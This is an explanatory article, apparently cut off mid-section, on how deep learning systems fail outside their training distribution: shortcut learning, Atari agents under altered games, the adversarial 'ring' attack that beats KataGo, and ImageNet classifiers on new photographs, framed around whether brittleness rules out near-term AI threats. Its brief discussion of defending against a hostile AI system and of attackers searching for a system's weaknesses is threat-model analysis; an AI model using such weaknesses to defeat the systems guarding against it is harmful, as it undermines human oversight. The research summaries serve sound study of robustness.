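# Brittleness of deep learning systems outside their training tasks, and what it implies for near-term capability forecasts

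## What brittleness means and why it matters for forecasts

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a large loss of performance when a task changes in a way that a competent person would barely notice or could easily handle. Critics have long called deep learning brittle. Deep learning is the method behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, in which a network of simple computing units learns a task from examples. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million worked solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved all but two of 3,000 scrambled boards that it had not seen in training. But when given a board one move away from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also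 failed on a board that was already solved.

Some people infer from such failures that AI will not pose serious threats soon. Others answer that the failures are patchy and shrinking, or that the threats do not depend on the missing abilities. The dispute is hard to follow because writers use "brittle" for several different faults.

### What a test score covers

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, by passing numbers through layers of units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the network answers an example, back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and a separate program adjusts the weights slightly. After enough repetitions, the network gets most of the examples right, although nobody has written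 down the rule it follows. A large language model learns the same way from text. Its input is a passage, and its output is a probability for each possible next word. Bhatia's model predicted puzzle moves instead of words.

Engineers then need to know whether the network can do more than repeat its examples. They usually check by shuffling the data and holding some of it back as a test set. Both parts therefore come from the same training distribution, which is the range of examples a system learned from and how often each kind appears. This test detects memorisation but not a rule that works only within that distribution, because the test data share any quirks of the training data.

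Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions. It had learned to use the position of each shape instead of the shape itself. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the test with the original layout, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

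Chance partly determines which of these rules a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues compared networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The networks scored about equally well on held-out data, but their results diverged on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that matters in practice. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Two networks trained the same way may therefore fail on different inputs, even if both have good test scores.

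### How new data can differ from old

Let $x$ stand for an input, $y$ for the right answer, and $P(x,y)$ for how often the pair occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a system learned from and those it meets in use:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

Examples that fall outside the training range are called out-of-distribution. The probability of an input $x$ occurring with an answer $y$ can be written as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, how often the input occurs times how likely the answer is given that input. It can also be written as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, how often the answer occurs times how likely the input is given that answer. Changing one factor in a product while holding the other fixed gives three kinds of shift, which *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes for hospital use.

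In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. For example, when a hospital buys scanners from another manufacturer, the same diseases appear in different-looking images. Bhatia's puzzle is another example, because the way to solve a board never changes, but only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none that close. Training pushes a network towards accuracy on the kinds of inputs it sees often, but does little to determine how it handles others.

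Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on a study with equal numbers of infected and healthy people, then used on the general population. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of infections and clears 90% of healthy people. In the study, a positive result is right 90% of the time. In a population where 1% are infected, it is right about 8% of the time, although the disease looks the same.

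Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. Before 2020, a doctor might have attributed certain patchy patterns on a chest X-ray to bacterial pneumonia. Afterwards, the correct label for the same image could be COVID-19. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the different kinds of shift can also occur together.

No method copes with every possible shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same. Nothing in the unlabelled pictures would reveal the change, and a person who hadn't been told would get every one wrong. The definition of brittleness refers to a competent person because otherwise every learner would count as brittle and the term would be uninformative.

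### Shortcuts, transfer and jaggedness

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right, so it fails elsewhere. Position was a shortcut in the star and moon pictures, and grass can be one for a network that learns to recognise cows. Shortcuts can carry real information. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks recorded a doctor's judgement, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse on the test. But they would be missing in the clinic if the network were used before a doctor examined the patient.

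Transfer is improvement on one task that results from training on a different one. It matters most where examples are scarce, because a system can then succeed only by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, described the technique as having "limited capacity for transfer", but he also used "transfer" to mean performance on altered versions of the same task. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, practice on exam questions might enable a model to handle any rewording of them without making it better at planning a conference.

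Jaggedness is very uneven ability across tasks that people find about equally hard. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner traces the term to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored. The study was a field experiment with management consultants. According to the summary in Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), it found that AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Toner gives the example of leading models in 2024, which answered about half the questions in a PhD-level set but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice.

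Toner attributes part of the unevenness to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries actions and those that score well become more likely. Because this method needs a dependable score, it works best on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as writing a proof or a program with tests. Toner argues that this is why AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming than in business strategy and event planning, which offer no comparable score.

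Jaggedness is variation in a model's performance across different tasks, while brittleness is variation between a task and an altered version of the same task. A model that always wrote good code and always drew bad diagrams, however the user phrased the request, would be jagged but not brittle. Real systems tend to be both. Gans notes that small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip a model's performance in ways that are hard to predict.

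Brittleness is different from low ability. If a system fails both the original task and the altered one, the change has not reduced its performance. People confuse the two because a silly mistake by a human usually indicates low ability. For example, someone who cannot finish a puzzle one move from the end will not be able to solve a scrambled one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that AI does not follow this pattern and is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others.

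Slow learning, or needing far more practice than a person does, is also a separate fault from brittleness, because a slow learner may still end up with a robust skill if the examples are varied enough. Marcus illustrated slow learning with an invented word. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can say at once whether they have any. Deep learning in 2018 had no mechanism for learning from a spoken definition and worked best with thousands to billions of examples. The illustration is now out of date, since language models can use a word that the user has just defined.

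That leaves unreliability on familiar tasks: errors on data just like the training data, with no shift at all.

### Lohn's case against the word

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) uses this last fault as half of its argument that "brittle" is a poor description of deep learning. The word implies that a component works very well within its design range and breaks readily outside it, and Lohn doubted both claims.

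Lohn compared the performance of image classifiers within their design range with the failure rates that engineers accept in safety-critical equipment. The best classifiers of the time correctly labelled somewhat under 90% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A system that judged ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to meet even the lowest aviation standard Lohn considered, one failure per thousand hours. Lohn called this a reliability problem, one that exists even when the data are familiar.

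To look outside the range, Lohn degraded a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, each at ten strengths. Five standard networks classified the degraded pictures without retraining. Accuracy often declined gradually. Under one kind of blur, it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. It sometimes dropped more suddenly, and many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Lohn also used published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, which allow a comparison with people. The figures are the percentage of words transcribed wrongly.

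| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 5.15 | 5.83 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94 | 4.85 |
| Indian accents | 22.89 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 21.59 | 11.84 |

Both did worse on harder recordings, the machine usually by more, and neither collapsed.

This evidence has limits, some of which Lohn acknowledges. The speech system may have had similar accents and noise in its training data, in which case the recordings were not out-of-distribution. Nobody showed the degraded pictures to human subjects. Two types of noise were so much harder for the networks than for people that Lohn tested them over a milder range. The design also favours smooth curves because it uses changes that come in degrees, such as blur. Not all changes do. For example, a puzzle one move from its solution is not a slightly degraded version of a scrambled one. Averaging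 over a thousand pictures can also produce a gentle slope even if the network switches abruptly from right to wrong on each of them. Lohn's results still count against treating brittleness as something a system either has or lacks, so a useful claim about brittleness should specify how the inputs changed and how much performance fell.

### The argument from brittleness

The argument from brittleness is the inference that because AI systems fail on slightly altered tasks, they will not pose serious threats soon. Spelled out, it has three premises:

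1. Current AI systems fail when tasks shift slightly.
2. A serious threat requires competence on many unfamiliar tasks.
3. The gap will not close within the period of the forecast.

If all three hold, serious threats are not near. This is a reconstruction, and the best-known critics have each supplied parts of it.

Marcus's 2018 critique supports the first premise and gives a technical reason for the third. In 1997 Marcus had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on odd ones, returning 14 when given 15. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had required a final 1. Marcus argued that the larger networks of 2018 had the same basic weakness, that deep learning offered no general solution to it, and that AI with human-like flexibility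 would need other methods. The paper mentions danger only in a parenthetical remark that apocalyptic fears still seemed the "stuff of science fiction" for now. Marcus gave no date and worried more that the field would get stuck on the wrong methods.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a more recent case in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). Mitchell writes that the strange failures of language models have persisted as the models have improved, and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The essay also makes an argument similar to the second premise, but about jobs instead of threats. It says that forecasts of mass automation rest on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items, while most jobs require people to connect tasks and adapt as circumstances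 change. Mitchell treats the unpredictability of these systems as a danger in its own right, and does not conclude that AI is safe for now.

A related view is that technology moves slowly from the laboratory to practical use. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that products face an endless variety of unforeseen cases, and that it often takes five or ten years to get from a successful prototype to a product fit for the mass market.

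The conclusion does not follow without the second premise. Toner, for example, thinks jaggedness may well last, and regards this as consistent with AI being "very, very disruptive" in the short run. Someone can accept every reported failure and still reject the argument by denying that AI fails at the dangerous tasks.

Different evidence bears on each premise. The best evidence for the claim that current systems fail under slight shifts is a matched test, in which the same system attempts a task and an altered copy of it. People attempt both versions too, to confirm that the alteration is slight. The system has to be current, because results from 2017 networks may not hold for today's. The test also needs a good harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during the test, because a poor one can make a capable model look brittle.

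Whether a serious threat requires competence on many unfamiliar tasks depends more on the threat than on the network. For a cyberattack, answering this means listing the steps and counting how many fall outside what the system was trained on. The consequences of failure also matter. An attacker who can try a thousand times and check each result may need to succeed only once, while a self-driving car in traffic has to get nearly every decision right. The system needs even less competence on unfamiliar tasks if people can take over the steps it does badly.

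Testing the claim that the gap will last requires measurements over time, including results from giving the same altered tasks to successive models, the trend in time horizon, and the record of earlier predictions. Time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It also matters how a gap closes. Developers can widen the training distribution to include the altered task, or a system can learn a rule that holds outside the distribution. Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that larger datasets alone would remove shortcuts, and Marcus's objection also concerns what happens outside the training examples. Wider training would not answer that objection, but it could still produce a dangerous system if developers can train on the tasks that make up the threat.

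## Game-playing programs that fail when the game or the opponent changes

Games are unusually good for testing whether AI systems fail when a task changes slightly, because a researcher can change one feature of a game, keep everything else the same and compare the scores. Programs that had mastered Atari video games scored far lower after a change of colour or the removal of an enemy. Programs that play the board game Go better than any human have lost repeatedly to an opponent that beginners can beat. These failures have different causes and bear differently on the argument from brittleness.

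### Learning a game from pixels and score

An agent is a program that chooses actions and receives feedback on them. Atari console games became a standard test for agents because they are varied and take little compute to run. The agent receives the screen and the score but no instructions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. Software shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gives the network the last four screens together, so that the input shows movement. The network outputs a probability for each joystick action and an estimate of the points still to come. The agent starts by playing almost at random and improves through reinforcement learning. Actions become more likely on similar screens when they lead to more points than the network estimated, and less likely when they lead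 to fewer. Training lasts for 200 million screens, or more than five weeks of play at the console's normal speed.

Researchers usually test a game-playing agent on the game it was trained on. This is a weaker check than testing an image classifier on held-out images, because the agent may see almost the same screens again.

### Breakout with the paddle moved

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a leading agent of the time, A3C, on the standard game and then tested it, without further training, on altered layouts in which the ball obeyed the same physics. One version raised the paddle by a few pixels. Another put a wall in the middle of the screen that the agent had to aim around. In a third, a group of bricks vanished when hit and reappeared somewhere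 else. The last had no bricks and three balls to keep in play.

A3C averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle, 9.6 with the wall, 6.8 with the moving bricks and −39 with three balls. The researchers worked at Vicarious, which was developing a rival method called the Schema Network. It learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and used them to plan its moves. It scored 41, 35, 21 and −0.1 on the same four versions, and 36 on standard Breakout, so raising the paddle did not lower its score.

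The researchers also tested whether A3C had learned what earns points. They trained it on randomly scattered bricks of eight colours, where six colours earned a point and two lost one. They then put the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. A3C showed no preference for the good side and scored close to zero.

A3C did worse than a rival in these tests, but we can't tell how much the changes to the game lowered its score, because Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for standard Breakout. They also trained it on only 200,000 screens, a thousandth of the number used in the set-up described above, and its scores with the raised paddle varied enormously from game to game. Some of the apparent brittleness may have come from A3C not having learned the original game well.

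### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues made the missing comparison. They also addressed another objection, that an agent might fail on an altered game simply because the alteration made it harder, since most of their changes made the games easier. They edited the console's memory while the game ran, which let them freeze an enemy or recolour an object without changing the rest of the game. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 games.

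The study used 17 games and about 30 variations of them to test six kinds of agent that learn from pixels. The agents had trained only on the original games. For comparison, about 130 people recruited online each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The table shows average scores before and after the change for people and for two of the agents, PPO and IMPALA.

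| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stop moving | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
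| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games in the human study. IMPALA, the most resilient of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

The percentages need care. Blüml and colleagues calculated each player's change relative to that player's own starting point, after subtracting what random button presses would score. With $M$ for the player's score and $R$ for the random score, the change is

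$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

Random play in Pong scores about −20.6 in both versions, so PPO's change is about −85% and the human change about +55%. Yet their final scores were similar, at −15 for PPO and −12 for the humans. The alteration reduced PPO from very strong play to a beginner's level, not far below the people in the study, who had been playing for half an hour.

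The selection of games also matters, because the researchers picked variations for the human study on which most agents had already done badly and which they expected people to handle. Other variations did not lower scores. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red slightly raised PPO's score, and IMPALA's score in StarGunner rose fivefold when the flying enemies stopped moving. The same change could also affect agents differently. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel cut the score of DQN, an older agent, from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three pixels cut it to 475. The same shifts lowered IMPALA's score by 10% and 28%. The study shows that large failures under trivial changes are common in these agents, but a given change may be harmless.

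### Why training does not favour the rule over the pattern

The clearest example is Pong, where the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. According to Blüml and colleagues, earlier experiments found that agents used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. This shortcut is hard to detect because heat maps of which pixels influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, just as they would if the agent had learned the game properly.

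A policy is the rule by which an agent turns screens into actions. Let $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ be the average score of a policy $\pi$ in the training game. Suppose that $\pi_{\text{ball}}$ follows the ball, that $\pi_{\text{paddle}}$ follows the opponent, and that they choose the same action on every screen that comes up in training. Then

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{ball}}) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{paddle}})$$

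The score is the only feedback, so training does not favour either policy. The difference appears only when the opponent stops following the ball. Similarly, if the player's boxer is white on every training screen, nothing in training determines what the network does with a red one.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. The change to this game was of a different kind, because it removed the monkeys. Agents had learned to put punching ahead of reaching the joey, and without monkeys they scored nothing. A person can tell from the picture that the joey is the goal and walk to it, but the agents had only points to guide them, and the monkeys had been their main source of points.

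Some shortcuts disappear when an agent gets better input, but knowing where objects are does not tell it what they are for. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the positions or outlines of objects instead of raw pixels. One such agent's score fell only from 94 to 80 when its boxer turned red, and from 18 to 12 against the motionless Pong opponent. But in Seaquest, a submarine game, its score fell from 1,656 to zero when the enemies disappeared.

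### Training on thousands of levels

If the agents fail because their training screens are so alike, more varied training should help. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels that vary in layout, artwork and starting positions. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones.

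Agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The researchers also imitated ordinary Atari training by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents got through the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but when the order was made random, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

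Larger networks also learned faster and did better on new levels, while the small network often used for Atari almost completely failed to learn. With enough training levels, a network scores best by learning a policy that works on all of them rather than by memorising each one.

This improvement came from widening the training distribution. The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so the Procgen results do not show that the agents would cope with a frozen enemy or a change in scoring. A moderate amount of variety is also not enough. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes significant gaps between training and test scores in all 16 games for leading methods such as PPO, under a standard protocol that allows 200 or 500 training levels.

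### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo also searches through continuations, and the number of steps in that search, called visits, measures how much it looks ahead.

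Self-play can leave some of a program's weaknesses unexposed, even though each side gains by exploiting the other's mistakes, because the same program plays both sides. If it doesn't recognise a certain danger, it won't learn to create that danger for its opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a separate program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played only against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not give the adversary its weights. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it started winning, and then versions that searched more.

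The first adversary exploited what looks like a technicality. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no credit for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary scattered stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as though the game were won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game in its favour. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

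Repeating the attack exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then captures the ring of KataGo stones from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but in five losing games that the researchers examined, it failed to find the move that would have saved it even with a billion visits.

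The adversary is a poor player. A Go novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its moves are bad from the opening onwards, and KataGo, which beats professionals, soon builds a lead that would normally decide the game. The adversary recovers and wins only because KataGo ignores the threat to the ring. A human opponent sees the threat and defends.

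People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against the top-ranked KataGo program on the same server. He won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat almost anyone. The same method worked against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other players later used it against several more. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgement of ring-shaped groups, not a quirk of one network's weights. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

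### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program. The new adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

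In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after another year of training, along with two of their own. For the first, they trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender faced a series of new attacks. For the second, they trained a strong Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might fail to recognise a large ring of stones, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

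| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. All the other attacks in the table used rings that differed in size, location or contents. People find every version easy to answer, so the defenders had learned to handle particular rings but not the general danger.

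The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks can't be the sole cause of the weakness. Self-play is now a leading possible cause.

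The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how a current one would perform. People still rely on the program despite this weakness. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses KataGo to analyse positions.

### Average-case and worst-case brittleness

The Atari agents and KataGo are brittle in different senses. Let $\ell(x)$ be the performance that a system loses under a change $x$, and $P_{\text{use}}(x)$ how often that change occurs in use. Average-case brittleness means that the expected loss is large:

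$$\sum_x P_{\text{use}}(x)\,\ell(x)$$

Worst-case brittleness means that the largest loss is large, among the changes $A$ that an opponent could bring about:

$$\max_{x \in A}\,\ell(x)$$

If one opponent in 100,000 used the ring attack, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, but KataGo would still almost certainly lose to that opponent. Tests against randomly chosen opponents would almost never reveal this weakness, so researchers have to search for such failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares targeted and random testing on models that predict chess moves. One attacker chooses whichever legal move makes an illegal reply most likely, and another chooses legal moves at random.

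Finding the ring attack took more than 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but a person can learn it from game records. If many players took it up, a worst-case failure would become a common one. Blüml and colleagues also chose their Atari changes deliberately, but they did not need to train an opponent against each agent. A new colour or a stationary enemy was enough to cause failures, and changes of that sort happen without anyone intending harm.

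The Atari results strongly support the premise that current AI systems fail when tasks shift slightly, but mainly for agents that start with no knowledge and train on a single unvarying game. They are much weaker evidence about systems with broad training. Most of the agents use methods from 2015 to 2018, and the Procgen results show that more varied training levels and larger models both reduce the problem. Language models have far more prior knowledge to apply to unfamiliar games, and the ARC-AGI puzzles are a better test of them. KataGo supports the premise only if "slight shifts" include those that someone has searched for. It remains superhuman against ordinary opponents, even though almost every game soon reaches a position it has never seen.

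If a serious threat requires competence on many unfamiliar tasks, average-case brittleness would offer real protection, because an agent that fails when a colour changes would be of little use in varied surroundings. KataGo's weakness offers much less protection, because a program can have a gross defect and still beat everyone who does not know about it. To find the defect, Wang and colleagues needed a copy of the network to query and time to play against it at length, and someone defending against a hostile AI system might have neither.

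Worst-case brittleness can also add to the danger, because when an AI system guards something, an attacker can search for its weakness. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences.

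## Image classifiers on new photographs

Each Atari agent had trained on a single game, so narrow training could explain its failures. Image classifiers had much broader training. ImageNet has more than a million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Yet in 2019 two research teams found that classifiers trained on it did much worse on new photographs of the same kinds of object. Almost nothing researchers tried reduced the gap until 2021, when a model trained on a far wider range of pictures closed much of it.

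### A second test set made by the first recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, for pictures uploaded in the same period. Paid crowd workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and marked those that showed a given object, as the original workers had. Each grid also contained pictures from the old test set, so the researchers could measure how often workers picked those and choose new pictures that workers picked about as often. After removing mistakes by hand, they had a test set of 10,000 pictures, ten for each category, now called ImageNetV2.

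Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues put the loss at about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both sets, and the best classifier slipped only to third. A straight line described the relation well, with accuracies in percent:

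$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. This counts against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their networks to the old pictures during years of testing on them, because the newest networks should then have improved less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Chance could not explain the drop, since with 10,000 pictures it accounts for only about a point in either direction.

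That left a small difference between the two sets of pictures. To see how much the selection mattered, the researchers made another version from the pictures that workers had picked most often. On this version, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old test. The labels were correct in both new versions, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them, about the same as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks since AlexNet.

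Recht and colleagues also offered a simple model of why the ranking held, though they did not present it as the true explanation. Suppose that each classifier has a skill $s$, and that the difficulty of the pictures in a test set follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With one further assumption about how skill and difficulty combine, accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

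where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A harder test set has a larger $\mu$, which lowers every score but leaves the classifiers in order of skill. In this model, two classifiers that tie on the old test must also tie on the new one.

People do not seem to find the new pictures harder. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which humans scored about equally well on both sets. The drop therefore fits the definition of brittleness, but it is not a collapse, since the classifier still gets 72% right among 1,000 categories.

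### Household objects in unusual positions

ImageNetV2 stayed as close as possible to the original ImageNet, whereas *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately varied the orientation and location of objects. Photographs shared online tend to show objects the usual way up and in the usual places, so a classifier can rely on both.

Nearly 6,000 crowd workers photographed things in their own homes. Each worker received the name of an object, one of four rooms to photograph it in, and one of three camera angles. An animated box on the worker's phone turned into a randomly chosen position, which the worker had to copy with the object. Workers saw no example pictures, because these might have influenced which chair or teapot they chose. The researchers discarded about half of the photographs, many of them because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. They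 kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

Six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these 113 categories than on the same categories in ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95% right when asked which objects were present. The newer classifiers did better than the older ones on both collections, but the gap between the collections did not narrow.

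The researchers had recorded how each picture was set up, so they could trace the cause of the lost accuracy. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and the gap was about 15 points for rooms and about 15 for camera angles. When they counted only pictures taken in favourable conditions, most of the lost accuracy came back. Retraining the last layer of one network, ResNet-152, on eight ObjectNet pictures per category raised its accuracy from 29% to only 39%, and using 64 per category raised it to only 50%.

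Part of the drop came from clutter. When Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, cropped each picture to the object, the classifiers' accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, but a gap of at least 15 points remained.

### Texture instead of shape

An experiment from the previous year suggests why an unusual view might cause so much trouble. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) made images with conflicting shapes and textures, using software that repaints one picture with the surface of another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard network, ResNet-50, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% and divided nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan. People mostly classify such images by shape.

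The network had learned to use texture as a shortcut. When the researchers trained the same network design on a restyled version of ImageNet, it learned to use shape. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training pictures rather than the network design, which suggests that different pictures could remove it.

In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues argued that many of deep learning's failures come from shortcuts. They also noted that similar problems are known in animal psychology and education, so shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. On that view, finding a shortcut in a network is not evidence that it can never learn the intended rule.

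### Effective robustness

By 2020 researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers more robust, but it was hard to tell which ones worked. A better classifier usually scores higher on every test, so a higher score on ImageNetV2 may reflect general improvement and nothing more. Taori and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They took 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, plotted accuracy on the standard test against accuracy on a shifted one, and fitted a line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

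$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

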